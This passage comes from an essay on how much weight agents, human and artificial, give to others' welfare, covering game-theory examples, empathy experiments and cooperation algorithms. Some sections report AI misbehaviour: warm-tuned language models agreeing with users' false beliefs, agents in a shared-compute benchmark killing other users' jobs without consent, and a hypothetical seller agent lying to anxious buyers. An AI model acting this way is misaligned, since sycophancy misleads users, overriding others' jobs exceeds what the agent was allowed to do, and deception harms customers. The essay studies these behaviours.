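Equal weighting is therefore a natural benchmark, but it does not guarantee a good result when the agents' choices affect each other. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple game to show that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish agents don't have. This could happen, for example, when two colleagues can each keep an old file format or switch to a new one. If both switch, each gets 3, and if both keep the old format, each gets 2. If only one switches, that person gets 2.5 and the other gets 0. Selfish colleagues both switch, because switching is better for each whatever the other does. But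 if both are using the old format and one switches alone, that person gains 0.5 and the other loses 2. With λ above 0.2, neither wants to go first, and they can remain stuck with the worse format. They could solve this by agreeing to switch on the same day, since both would want to keep that agreement.

The essay's other result is that people who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can produce a lower total than people who care only about themselves. This can happen even without a coordination problem.

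The economists Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, criticise the view that altruism reliably benefits families and other groups. They argue that altruists are often open to exploitation, as the empathic agent was in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its partner always defected. They add that an altruist may do something undesirable just to discourage later exploitation. For example, a mother might spend her savings early so that a spendthrift son has nothing to ask for.

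They also point out that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayal. In the Harvest game, a player who imposes a fine loses 1 and the target loses 50. A selfish player counts only its own loss of 1, but a player with a λ of only 0.1 counts a weighted loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9. Such a player might let others strip the apple patches, which would leave everyone worse off, including the players it chose not to fine.

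### The Samaritan's dilemma

In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975), the economist James Buchanan described how compassion can undermine itself. According to ProMarket, economists usually use the phrase for cases where a benevolent person or institution gives money to people in need who do not use it to improve their situation.

Suppose a man can work, which leaves him 3 better off after subtracting the effort, or do nothing and gain nothing. His sister can then give up 2 to help him. Her help is worth 4 to him if he has not worked and only 1 if he has. With a λ of 0.4, she helps only if he has not worked, because 0.4 × 4 is more than 0.6 × 2 but 0.4 × 1 is less. He does nothing, since that gets him 4 and working gets him 3.

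Together they gain 2, when they could have gained 3. The sister also does worse by her own objective, which is 0.4 for the first outcome and 1.2 for the second. If her λ were below 1/3, she would not help and he would work.

She would do better if she could decide first and stick to it. Dijkstra (2006), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, works out when the order of moves matters. An altruist who moves last can get the result she most wants only if the selfish person cannot change how much she must give up to raise his payoff. Here he can change it, because his sister must give up 2 to make him 1 better off if he has worked, but only 0.5 if he has not.

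Altruism does not account for all of this. Dughera and Marciano, in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, note that Buchanan assumed nothing about the Samaritan's motives. When they added altruism to the original model, it did not explain the dilemma on its own. They also consider the displeasure a Samaritan may feel at helping someone who does not return the goodwill. A program with no λ, only a fixed rule to feed anyone who is hungry, could have the same effect as the sister. The example also assumes that the man can work, and many people who need help have not chosen to need it. One possible remedy is to make concern depend on how the other person behaves.

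### Larger weights make mistakes more expensive

An agent will give up at most λ/(1 − λ) units of its own payoff for each unit it believes the other will gain. This limit is 1 at λ = 0.5, 4 at λ = 0.8 and 9 at λ = 0.9. Because the limit depends on what the agent believes, a higher λ also makes it give up more when that belief is wrong.

The robot that judges a cat's situation by its own rewards might estimate that carrying the cat to a wall socket is worth 2 to the cat, when it actually makes the cat 1 worse off. With λ = 0.2, the robot will carry the cat there only if doing so lowers its own reward by less than 0.5. With λ = 0.8, it will do so if the loss is less than 8. The robot that gives more weight to the cat's reward therefore bothers the cat in more situations and uses more of its own battery.

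However, a high weight also gives an agent more reason to check before acting, provided it knows it might be wrong. Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or -2 to someone. Acting immediately is worth 1 to that person on average, while asking first and acting only if the answer is yes is worth 2. If asking lowers the robot's own payoff by 0.5, it will ask when λ is above 1/3. The danger comes from combining a high weight with too much confidence, and a designer can reduce the confidence without reducing the weight.

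Concern may also change which part of someone's welfare people give more weight. *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration* (Jenkins, 2019) reports three experiments in which people considered accident victims whose lives could be saved only if their suffering continued. Participants with more empathy for a victim were more inclined to let the victim die. This preference was also stronger for friends than for strangers, and for people whose perspective participants had taken than for people they had considered from a distance.

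These experiments don't show which choice was right, but they do show a problem for any model that multiplies a single number for the other's welfare by λ. Two agents with the same λ could make opposite choices for a patient if one mainly counted pain and the other mainly counted years of life. An agent that estimates welfare from faces and voices would probably give more weight to pain, because it can't detect years of life from those signals.

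### Favouring the person in view

Most of the models so far involve only one other agent, so they cannot show how concern for one person affects someone else. Suppose a helper has a single dose of medicine that would do 3 units of good for Ann or 5 for Ben. The helper gives it to Ann if it weights her good more than 5/3 as heavily as Ben's. If the helper has no model of Ben, it gives his good zero weight, and Ann gets the medicine even if it does her very little good.

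*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) tested whether feeling empathy for one person makes people unfair to others. In the first experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned other people to tasks. In the second, called "Playing God", they could move someone named Sheri Summers into a group that would receive help immediately. The researchers led some participants to feel empathy for one of the people affected.

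Participants who had not been led to feel empathy tended to follow a principle of justice. Those who had were significantly more likely to break it in favour of the person they felt for. In the first experiment, the participants who showed favouritism agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair and less moral, so their concern for one person evidently outweighed a principle they still remembered.

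Later results on giving money are mixed. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. According to *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, people who had seen displays of a suffering recipient were willing to give away over 70 per cent of their money. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* found no such effect in a dictator game with real money, where participants did a standard perspective-taking exercise. The difference may lie in the method, since seeing someone suffer gives a player reason to think that person needs money, while imagining a stranger's point of view gives no particular reason to think so.

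Wang (2025), in *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, studied 111 Chinese children aged 10 to 12 using an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Children led to feel empathic concern were more likely to accept offers that gave them less than the other player, and more likely to reject offers that gave them more. Wang concludes that concern takes priority over fairness. Accepting less fits that conclusion, but rejecting more is harder to explain by concern alone, because it also takes away the other child's smaller share.

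People also don't feel more as the number of people in need grows. *Compassion Fade* compared reactions to one needy child and to two, each identified by a photograph, name and age. People reported stronger feelings and donated more for one child than for two.

An artificial agent need not have this last fault. If its program adds up the gains of everyone it represents, two children count twice as much as one. Strong empathy doesn't have to be narrow in people either, since the extreme altruists whom Carauleanu and colleagues cite made great sacrifices for others. Deciding whom the program should represent is harder. Empathic DQN considers only the nearest other agent, and the assistant in Yang and colleagues' experiments ignored the bystander.

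A designer can also add a rule about fairness without changing the agent's concern for others. In *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002) distinguish altruism, which aims at another person's welfare, from "principlism", which aims to uphold a moral principle. If these motives are separate, as they argue, the helper may favour Ann because of too weak a commitment to treating Ben fairly, rather than too much concern for her.

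### Warm chatbots and wrong answers

Developers often train language models to sound kind. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this makes the models less accurate. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's belief even when it is wrong.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on four sets of questions. The original models got 4 to 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's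 summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages.

The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
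| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. Models fine-tuned on cold, direct versions of the same conversations did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and only the smallest lost general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but a 7-point gap in error rates remained after controlling for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

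Whether this puts too much weight on the user depends on which of the user's goals one counts. Someone who asks a medical question wants the right answer, and a wrong one does not help them, however kindly the model puts it. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a reply leads users to infer good intentions, so their training rewarded signs of concern and gave no weight to the user's health. A model that cared about the user in the sense of λ would have more reason to correct a dangerous mistake.

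Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to favor harmony over honesty from human conversations, because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Nobody yet knows whether this would keep models both warm and honest. They also acknowledge that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice. The newest version of GPT-4o they tested dates from August 2024, so current models may behave differently.

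Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that sycophancy also depends on the type of input, the perspective it is written from and how certain the user claims to be. They propose a simple strategy that may reduce it. If a model agrees more readily with users who sound sure, it is responding to their tone more than their interests. A frightened patient who is certain of a wrong diagnosis needs correction more than one who is only wondering about it.

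### Harm that counts for nothing

An agent that gives others no weight may harm them without intending to, simply because the harm does not affect its score. Suppose a delivery robot saves 0.1 by driving over a gardener's seedlings, which costs the gardener 10. It will go around them if

λ · 10 > (1 − λ) · 0.1

so a λ of 0.01 is just enough. At λ = 0, it will drive over them however much they are worth. When a large harm is cheap to avoid, the difference between no concern and a little concern matters far more than the difference between a little and a lot.

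This works only if the robot represents the gardener and knows what the seedlings are worth. If it mistakes them for weeds, no value of λ will protect them. A rule to stay on the path would protect them without requiring the robot to understand gardening, but someone has to foresee the need for each rule.

### Understanding used to manipulate

Understanding others can make a selfish agent more dangerous. Suppose such an agent sells an item worth 6 to every buyer. It can charge 6 honestly, or falsely claim that the item is about to sell out and charge 8. Half the buyers are anxious and will pay 8 if they hear the claim. The other half are suspicious and will walk away.

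A seller that cannot tell anxious buyers from others would earn 4 on average by lying and 6 by being honest, so it tells the truth. A seller that can recognise anxious buyers lies only to them and earns 7 on average. Better theory of mind therefore leads the seller to lie, even though its values have not changed.

The lie moves 2 from the buyer to the seller, so concern for the buyer prevents it only when λ is above 0.5. A firm rule against deceiving customers would prevent it at any λ. The rule is probably the better protection when an agent's owner wants it to drive a hard bargain, because the owner then has a reason to keep λ low.

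People can understand others well without feeling strong concern for them. In *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, 508 people considered a dilemma in which a surgeon could sacrifice one person in a transplant to save others. The 87 who would go ahead scored 19.9 on a measure of empathic concern, compared with 24.5 for the rest. The two groups did not differ in perspective-taking.

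This shows that the two abilities vary separately, but not that people with less concern use their understanding to manipulate anyone. The question was hypothetical, and the answer they gave would save more lives. Someone who counts everyone equally might give the same answer as someone who feels little for the person on the operating table, so the answer is a poor guide to how much weight a person gives to others.

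Manipulation may not require deep understanding either. The title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* suggests that a model can persuade people without working out how their mental states lead to their behaviour. Restricting what a program knows about human minds may therefore protect people less than one would hope.

### Agents that each serve one user

An assistant that acts for one person gives everyone else less weight by design. This may be harmless until everyone has such an assistant. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when several people's agents have to share something, comparing teams of agents that each served one user with a single coordinator agent that served all the users.

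Paliskara and colleagues mention three earlier benchmarks that tested language models in more abstract social dilemmas. GovSim (2024) covers using a shared resource sustainably, CoopEval (2026) covers mechanisms that sustain cooperation, and DPBench (2026) covers when agents block each other over shared resources. The researchers object that these benchmarks score payoffs in a game, while people who delegate a task care whether it gets done.

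In one of the four settings, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent, and separate agents that could not achieved 7 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 per cent.

Many agents did nothing at all, which suggests that selfishness wasn't the main cause, since selfish agents would be expected to rush to claim the budget. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Adding a coordinator with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. Teams of four and eight that were instructed to rank jobs by value did even better than teams with the coordinator.

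Some agents overrode other people's interests. GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total value than other runs of the same scenario, so the interference may have been an improvement if everyone's interests are weighted equally, though not for the users whose jobs were killed.

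In two other settings, clear instructions more than closed the gap. In the merge queue, four users want their code repaired and added to a shared project before a deadline. In the clinic, urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so someone with a routine appointment has to give it up. The merge-queue figures are shares of the best possible value. The clinic figures show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

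| Setting and model | Coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge queue, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Merge queue, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% | 91.8% |

For the merge queue, the agents learned the release manager's order of priority, and a team lead announced which repair to drop. For the clinic, the agents had instructions not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call.

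The clinic agents failed their own patients, which is odd for agents loyal to a single user. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They may have given too much weight to the person with the routine appointment, or they may just have followed the ordinary habit of leaving bookings alone. A rule about what counts as urgent fixed most of the problem.

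The fourth setting involved group orders and bookings, where one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Much of the trouble was a lack of information. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94 per cent of runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them with no change.

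Missing information does not explain every failure, because agents that could see the request still honoured it only 56 to 68 per cent of the time. Rules against overriding other users helped the Claude teams but did not stop all overrides. Giving too little weight to other users may be part of the cause. The comparison with the coordinator cannot isolate this effect, because the coordinator both serves everyone and receives everyone's requests. Giving each separate agent all the requests, while leaving it responsible for one user, would show how much loyalty to that user matters on its own.

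*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a failure that concern for others could not fix. Nine agents each choose between two services, and the group completes all eight possible jobs if at least six agents ask service A and at least two ask service B. The researchers gave either the same random number to the whole group or a different one to each agent. With two of the models, Sol and Gemini, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly.

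If every agent follows the rule "choose A if the number is below 0.72" and each has a separate number, the agents spread out and complete about 7.4 jobs on average. With a shared number, all nine go to A and complete six jobs, or all nine go to B and complete two, for an average of about 4.9. Raising λ would not change this, because even agents that cared only about the group would all make the same choice.

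## Making concern depend on how the other behaves

An agent with a fixed λ treats a generous partner and a cheat alike, which is why the empathic agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma earned nothing from a partner that always defected. One remedy is to make the agent's concern depend on the partner's behaviour.

People also seem to adjust their concern to how others behave. Albarracin and colleagues cite the psychologist Jamil Zaki's 2014 work for the view that empathy is a motivated capacity, which people use more or less depending on the context, the expected drawbacks and their social goals. They also cite Weisz and Cikara's *Strategic regulation of empathy* (2021) for the idea that empathy has separate components. If it does, a person could still understand someone who cheats while caring less about them. A brain-imaging study by Singer and colleagues (2006) found that people's empathic responses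 to others vary with how fair they think those others are.

People also look ahead when they reciprocate. *Neural implementation of computational mechanisms underlying the continuous trade-off* fitted eighteen models to people's choices in a game that mixes cooperation and competition. A Bayesian model described the choices well. In models of this type, players match the cooperation they expect from a partner instead of copying the partner's last move, and the social context affects how closely they match it.

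### Sharing rewards with partners who help

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, turned this idea into an algorithm called LASE. A LASE agent gives part of its reward to others, and gives more to those whose actions helped it more than it expected. At each step, it does the following for every other agent:

1. It uses its own view of the scene to imagine what the other agent can see.
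2. It predicts from the imagined view how likely the other agent was to take each possible action.
3. It estimates how good the actual combination of actions was for itself, and how good it would have been if the other agent had acted differently.
4. It compares the actual value with the average it expected, and gives away a matching share of its reward.

The share that agent i gives to agent j is

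w_ij = [Q_i(actual actions) − Σ P(b) · Q_i(j does b instead)] / [(N − 1) · (best − worst)]

Here P(b) is the predicted probability that j takes action b, and N is the number of agents. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest values that j could have produced for i by changing only its own action. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing. Each agent then learns from the reward it keeps plus the gifts it receives, so gifts do not change the group's total reward.

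In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann cooperates and expects Ben to cooperate with probability 0.6. She gets 3 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects, so she expects 1.8. Ben cooperates, so Ann gets 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 more than she expected. The formula divides this by the range of rewards she could have received by cooperating, 3 − 0 = 3, so she gives Ben 1.2/3 = 0.4 of her reward. She keeps 1.8 points and he receives 1.2. If Ben had defected, the formula would have given −0.6, and Ann would have given him nothing.

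With two players, the share is always 0 when the partner defects and 1 minus the expected probability of cooperation when the partner cooperates. If Ann had been certain that Ben would cooperate, he would have received nothing for doing so.

### How well LASE works

Kong and colleagues first tested LASE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2. Ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting, while two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93 per cent of the time.

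The formula may explain why they stopped short of full cooperation. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability p and predict each other correctly. After gifts, cooperating is worth 1 − 1.2p more than defecting, so cooperation should rise until p is about 0.83. Beyond that point, the gifts are too small to offset the gain from defecting. The trained agents cooperated more often than this, perhaps because they could also respond to the previous round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same calculation predicts that cooperation would level off at only 0.67.

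The other four games take place on grids. In the coin game, an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Clean Up is a four-player version of the game with the polluted river. In the stag hunt, an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point or join at least one other agent to catch a stag worth 10, which they divide. In the snowdrift game, as in Zhao and colleagues' version, everyone gains 6 when an agent clears the drift, and the agent that clears it loses 4.

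LASE groups came close to the highest possible total reward in the stag hunt (20) and the snowdrift game (120). In the coin game and Clean Up, they avoided general defection but earned less than agents trained to maximise the group's total. Kong and colleagues also tried larger versions of two games with eight agents. The table shows the group's total reward.

| Method | Clean Up | Snowdrift game |
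|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |
| Inequity aversion | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| Reward for influencing others | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| Learned incentives for others (LIO) | 1.3 | 20.3 |
| Selfish learners | 0.1 | 135.0 |

LASE led clearly in Clean Up but only narrowly in the snowdrift game. If the payoffs stayed the same in the larger version, clearing all twelve drifts would have earned the group a reward of 528, so even the LASE group collected less than half of what was possible.

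Kong and colleagues then placed one LASE agent in Clean Up with three partners that followed fixed rules. It gave the largest share to the partner that always cleaned, less to one that moved at random, and least to one that only went after apples. In another test, the LASE agent played with three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to clean, which let the LASE agent and the other two collect apples. An agent trained to maximise the group's total achieved a similar total with the same kind of partners, but did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

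### Usefulness and need

LASE protects the agent from exploitation, but its gifts are closer to reciprocity than to concern. The value Q_i measures only what is good for the giver. The formula doesn't represent how badly the other agent needs the reward or how much that agent gave up to help.

LASE's perspective-taking is also narrow. The network that predicts the other's actions was trained to act using the agent's own rewards, so it predicts what the agent itself would do if it saw what the other sees. Training adjusts the imagined view so that the predicted actions match the real ones, much as EMOTE redraws a scene. But LASE uses the result only to judge how surprising the other's help was, whereas EMOTE uses it to estimate what the other wants.

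This limited perspective-taking contributes little to cooperation. When Kong and colleagues replaced the predictions with equal probabilities for every action, the agents learned somewhat more slowly and earned slightly less. The predictions mainly made gifts smaller, by 11 to 35 per cent depending on the game.

Rewarding surprise can favor an unpredictable partner over a dependable one. If a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability p and the agent predicts this correctly, the partner's average share is p(1 − p). This is highest for a partner that cooperates half the time and zero for one that always cooperates. The dependable cleaner probably received large gifts because the agent based its predictions on a selfish policy and so never fully anticipated the cleaning.

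Gifts may also be poor compensation. In one Clean Up run, a single agent did all the cleaning and never ate an apple. Kong and colleagues counted gifts as income and gave the LASE groups an equality score of 0.80 (1 is perfect equality), compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, object that agents who clean in such groups never receive any reward from the task itself. Gifts would make up for this if the points represented money, but not if they represented food, because the cleaner would still go hungry.

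### Copying and forgiving

Tit-for-tat protects a player from exploitation without any model of the partner. Over 100 rounds against a partner that always defects, it loses only the first round and finishes with 99 points to the partner's 104.

Tit-for-tat's weakness is that it treats an accidental defection like a deliberate one. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. While they alternate, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. The next accident may restore cooperation, or it may leave both defecting for 1 point each a round.

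Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with a fixed probability g. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points immediately, but has a 1 − g chance of losing 3 points to retaliation in the next round. Occasional defection therefore raises the partner's average score if g is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, a feud that starts by accident lasts two more rounds on average, so a player can forgive quite quickly without encouraging exploitation. However, this limit depends on the payoffs, which a player in an unfamiliar situation may not know.

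A player can also judge a partner on its whole record. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied a player that uses Bayes' rule to estimate how its partner responds to cooperation and defection, then adopts the partner's most probable strategy. They tested it in games where any defection depletes a rich shared resource. In simulated populations, the strategy raised cooperation and came to dominate, but only when ordinary tit-for-tat was absent. *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) describes a generous version that defects less often than its estimate of the partner suggests.

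### Caring about those who care

These rules copy behaviour and give the partner's welfare no weight. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that does give it weight. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values outcomes by

U_i = R_i + Σ B_ij · R_j

where R is each agent's payoff and B_ij is how strongly agent i believes that agent j values others by this same rule. With one partner, this amounts to λ = B/(1 + B). The agent starts with B = 0.5, or λ = 1/3, and reaches equal weighting when it is certain.

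Suppose an agent can pay 1 to give its partner 3. It will do so if 3B > 1, or B > 1/3. B starts at 0.5, and the agent splits the remaining probability equally between the partner being selfish and being always altruistic. The partner then gets a chance to give but keeps its money, though it has no reason for distrust. If actions go wrong one time in ten, a selfish partner would do this with probability 0.9 and each of the other types with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, B falls to 0.17, so the agent stops giving.

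If the same thing happens after a long friendship has raised B to 0.9, B falls only to 0.64. The agent treats the refusal as a probable accident and keeps giving. A second refusal in a row reduces B to 0.18. The agent is therefore more forgiving towards a trusted partner, without a separate rule for forgiveness.

It can also recognise justified retaliation. If the agent has just refused to give, its partner's refusal may be a reasonable response, so B falls less. This makes feuds less likely than under tit-for-tat, which treats every defection alike.

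Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations in which successful types of agent spread. The costs, benefits and available actions changed with every interaction, so no agent could rely on a strategy made for a single game. The Reciprocator became the most common type once each pair met at least three times. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation among simpler strategies collapsed when more than 10 per cent of actions went wrong, but the Reciprocator still did best at two to three times that error rate.

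Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent, the Reciprocator, a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those who share its rule. That excludes unconditional altruists as well as cheats. As the Reciprocator becomes sure that a partner is an unconditional altruist, B falls towards zero, and the agent no longer has a reason to spare that partner's interests. When the two interact only with each other, it is slow to tell the altruist from another Reciprocator, because both usually cooperate. It learns faster if it can watch the altruist help selfish agents.

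### Adjusting the weight during learning

Albarracin and colleagues have not yet built an agent whose λ changes. They propose lowering λ when the partner seems to care little and raising it when the partner reciprocates, and they report ongoing work in which λ depends on the agent's own resources. An agent that gives less when it is running low would resemble the people in Zaki's account, who weigh what they stand to lose. But they warn that an agent that learns when a model of others is useful could use it either to cooperate or to exploit.

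Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, adjusts the balance between an agent's own return and the group's average. For each, it calculates a gradient, the direction in which changing the policy would raise that return fastest. If the two gradients conflict, the agent follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, minus the part that would reduce the other. For example, an agent doing worse than average might have a gradient of (1, 0) while the group's is (−1, 1). It would then move along (0.5, 0.5), which raises its own return and leaves the group's unchanged.

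Kim and Sycara prove that all agents' returns become equal under certain assumptions, including that every agent uses FCGrad. The method offers little protection from an agent that does not use it. Suppose an FCGrad agent learns only its probability of cooperating, and its partner always defects. Defecting would raise the agent's own payoff from 0 to 1 but reduce the pair's average from 2.5 to 1. FCGrad removes the part of the agent's update that harms the group, which here is the whole update, so the agent keeps cooperating and earning nothing.

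In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), agents exchange rewards directly. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours, and each neighbour compares it with its own recent average reward. If the agent reports 5 and its only neighbour averages 1, the agent loses 4 and the neighbour gains 4. Because the comparison uses an average, the exchange responds more to persistent exploitation than to one bad round. The method also kept agents cooperating when the scale of the payoffs changed, which caused earlier methods with fixed incentives to fail.

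However, a cheating agent could avoid the transfer by reporting a low reward. Like the ledger that Mohamed and colleagues used, the exchange also depends on who has earned more, so an agent that was merely lucky transfers as much as one that exploited its neighbour.

### Partners who cannot give anything back

The main objection to conditional concern is that some of those who most need help can never return it, such as a young child or an unconscious patient. In Yoshida and Man's first experiment, the hungry Partner could take no actions. A Possessor using LASE would have had no reason to feed it, because the Partner could do nothing to benefit the Possessor. The formula would also divide zero by zero, since the Partner's best and worst effects on the Possessor would be the same.

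When a partner cannot act, tit-for-tat has no move to copy, so its next move depends on whether its designer records doing nothing as a defection. The Bayesian Reciprocator does better if it knows what its partner could have done. A partner with no choices provides no evidence of selfishness, so B stays at 0.5 and the agent keeps a λ of 1/3. An agent that mistakes inability for unwillingness would lose this advantage and might conclude that a patient who cannot answer is unfriendly.

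Forgiveness is a good way to end accidental feuds, but it does little for someone who can never cooperate. A generous tit-for-tat player that counts inaction as defection will help that person only a third of the time.

A minimum level of concern would help more. With a floor of λ = 0.1, an agent still helps when the other gains more than nine times what the agent gives up. It would give up 1 to provide a meal worth 10 to a starving partner. It would not cooperate with a persistent defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where giving up 1 brings the partner only 4. A cheat could still ask for many small favours, so the agent might also need a limit on the total it gives to anyone able to return the help. The right floor depends on the stakes, and an agent that overestimates how much others gain would give too much even at 0.1.

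Reputation can protect cooperation between strangers. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations, Reciprocators thrived even when no pair met twice, provided enough of their actions were public. But selfish agents took over once observers misread about 7.5 per cent of actions. Someone who cannot act cannot earn a reputation for generosity, but others can earn one by helping them, because observers would count the help as evidence that the helper cares about others. This gives even a selfish agent a reason to help, but only when others are watching. Albarracin and colleagues expect reputation to reduce the λ needed for cooperation, though they have not tested this.

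Outside rules can protect a caring agent without making it care less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting never gains a player more than 2 points, so a fine above 2 points for each defection would make even a selfish partner cooperate. A rule can also require an agent to feed a helpless partner, whatever the agent's own λ. Someone has to enforce such rules, recognise violations, and speak for those who cannot ask for protection. Violations are harder to recognise in a hospital ward than in a game that labels one of the moves as defection.

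A designer could also separate concern from trust. People may refuse to lend money to a brother who gambles but still drive him to hospital when he is ill. Similarly, an agent could give its partner's ordinary gains a weight that falls when the partner cheats, and its partner's serious needs a weight that stays fixed. It would then have to tell a real need from a fake one, as Zhao and colleagues' agent did when it checked its partner's surroundings before attempting a rescue.
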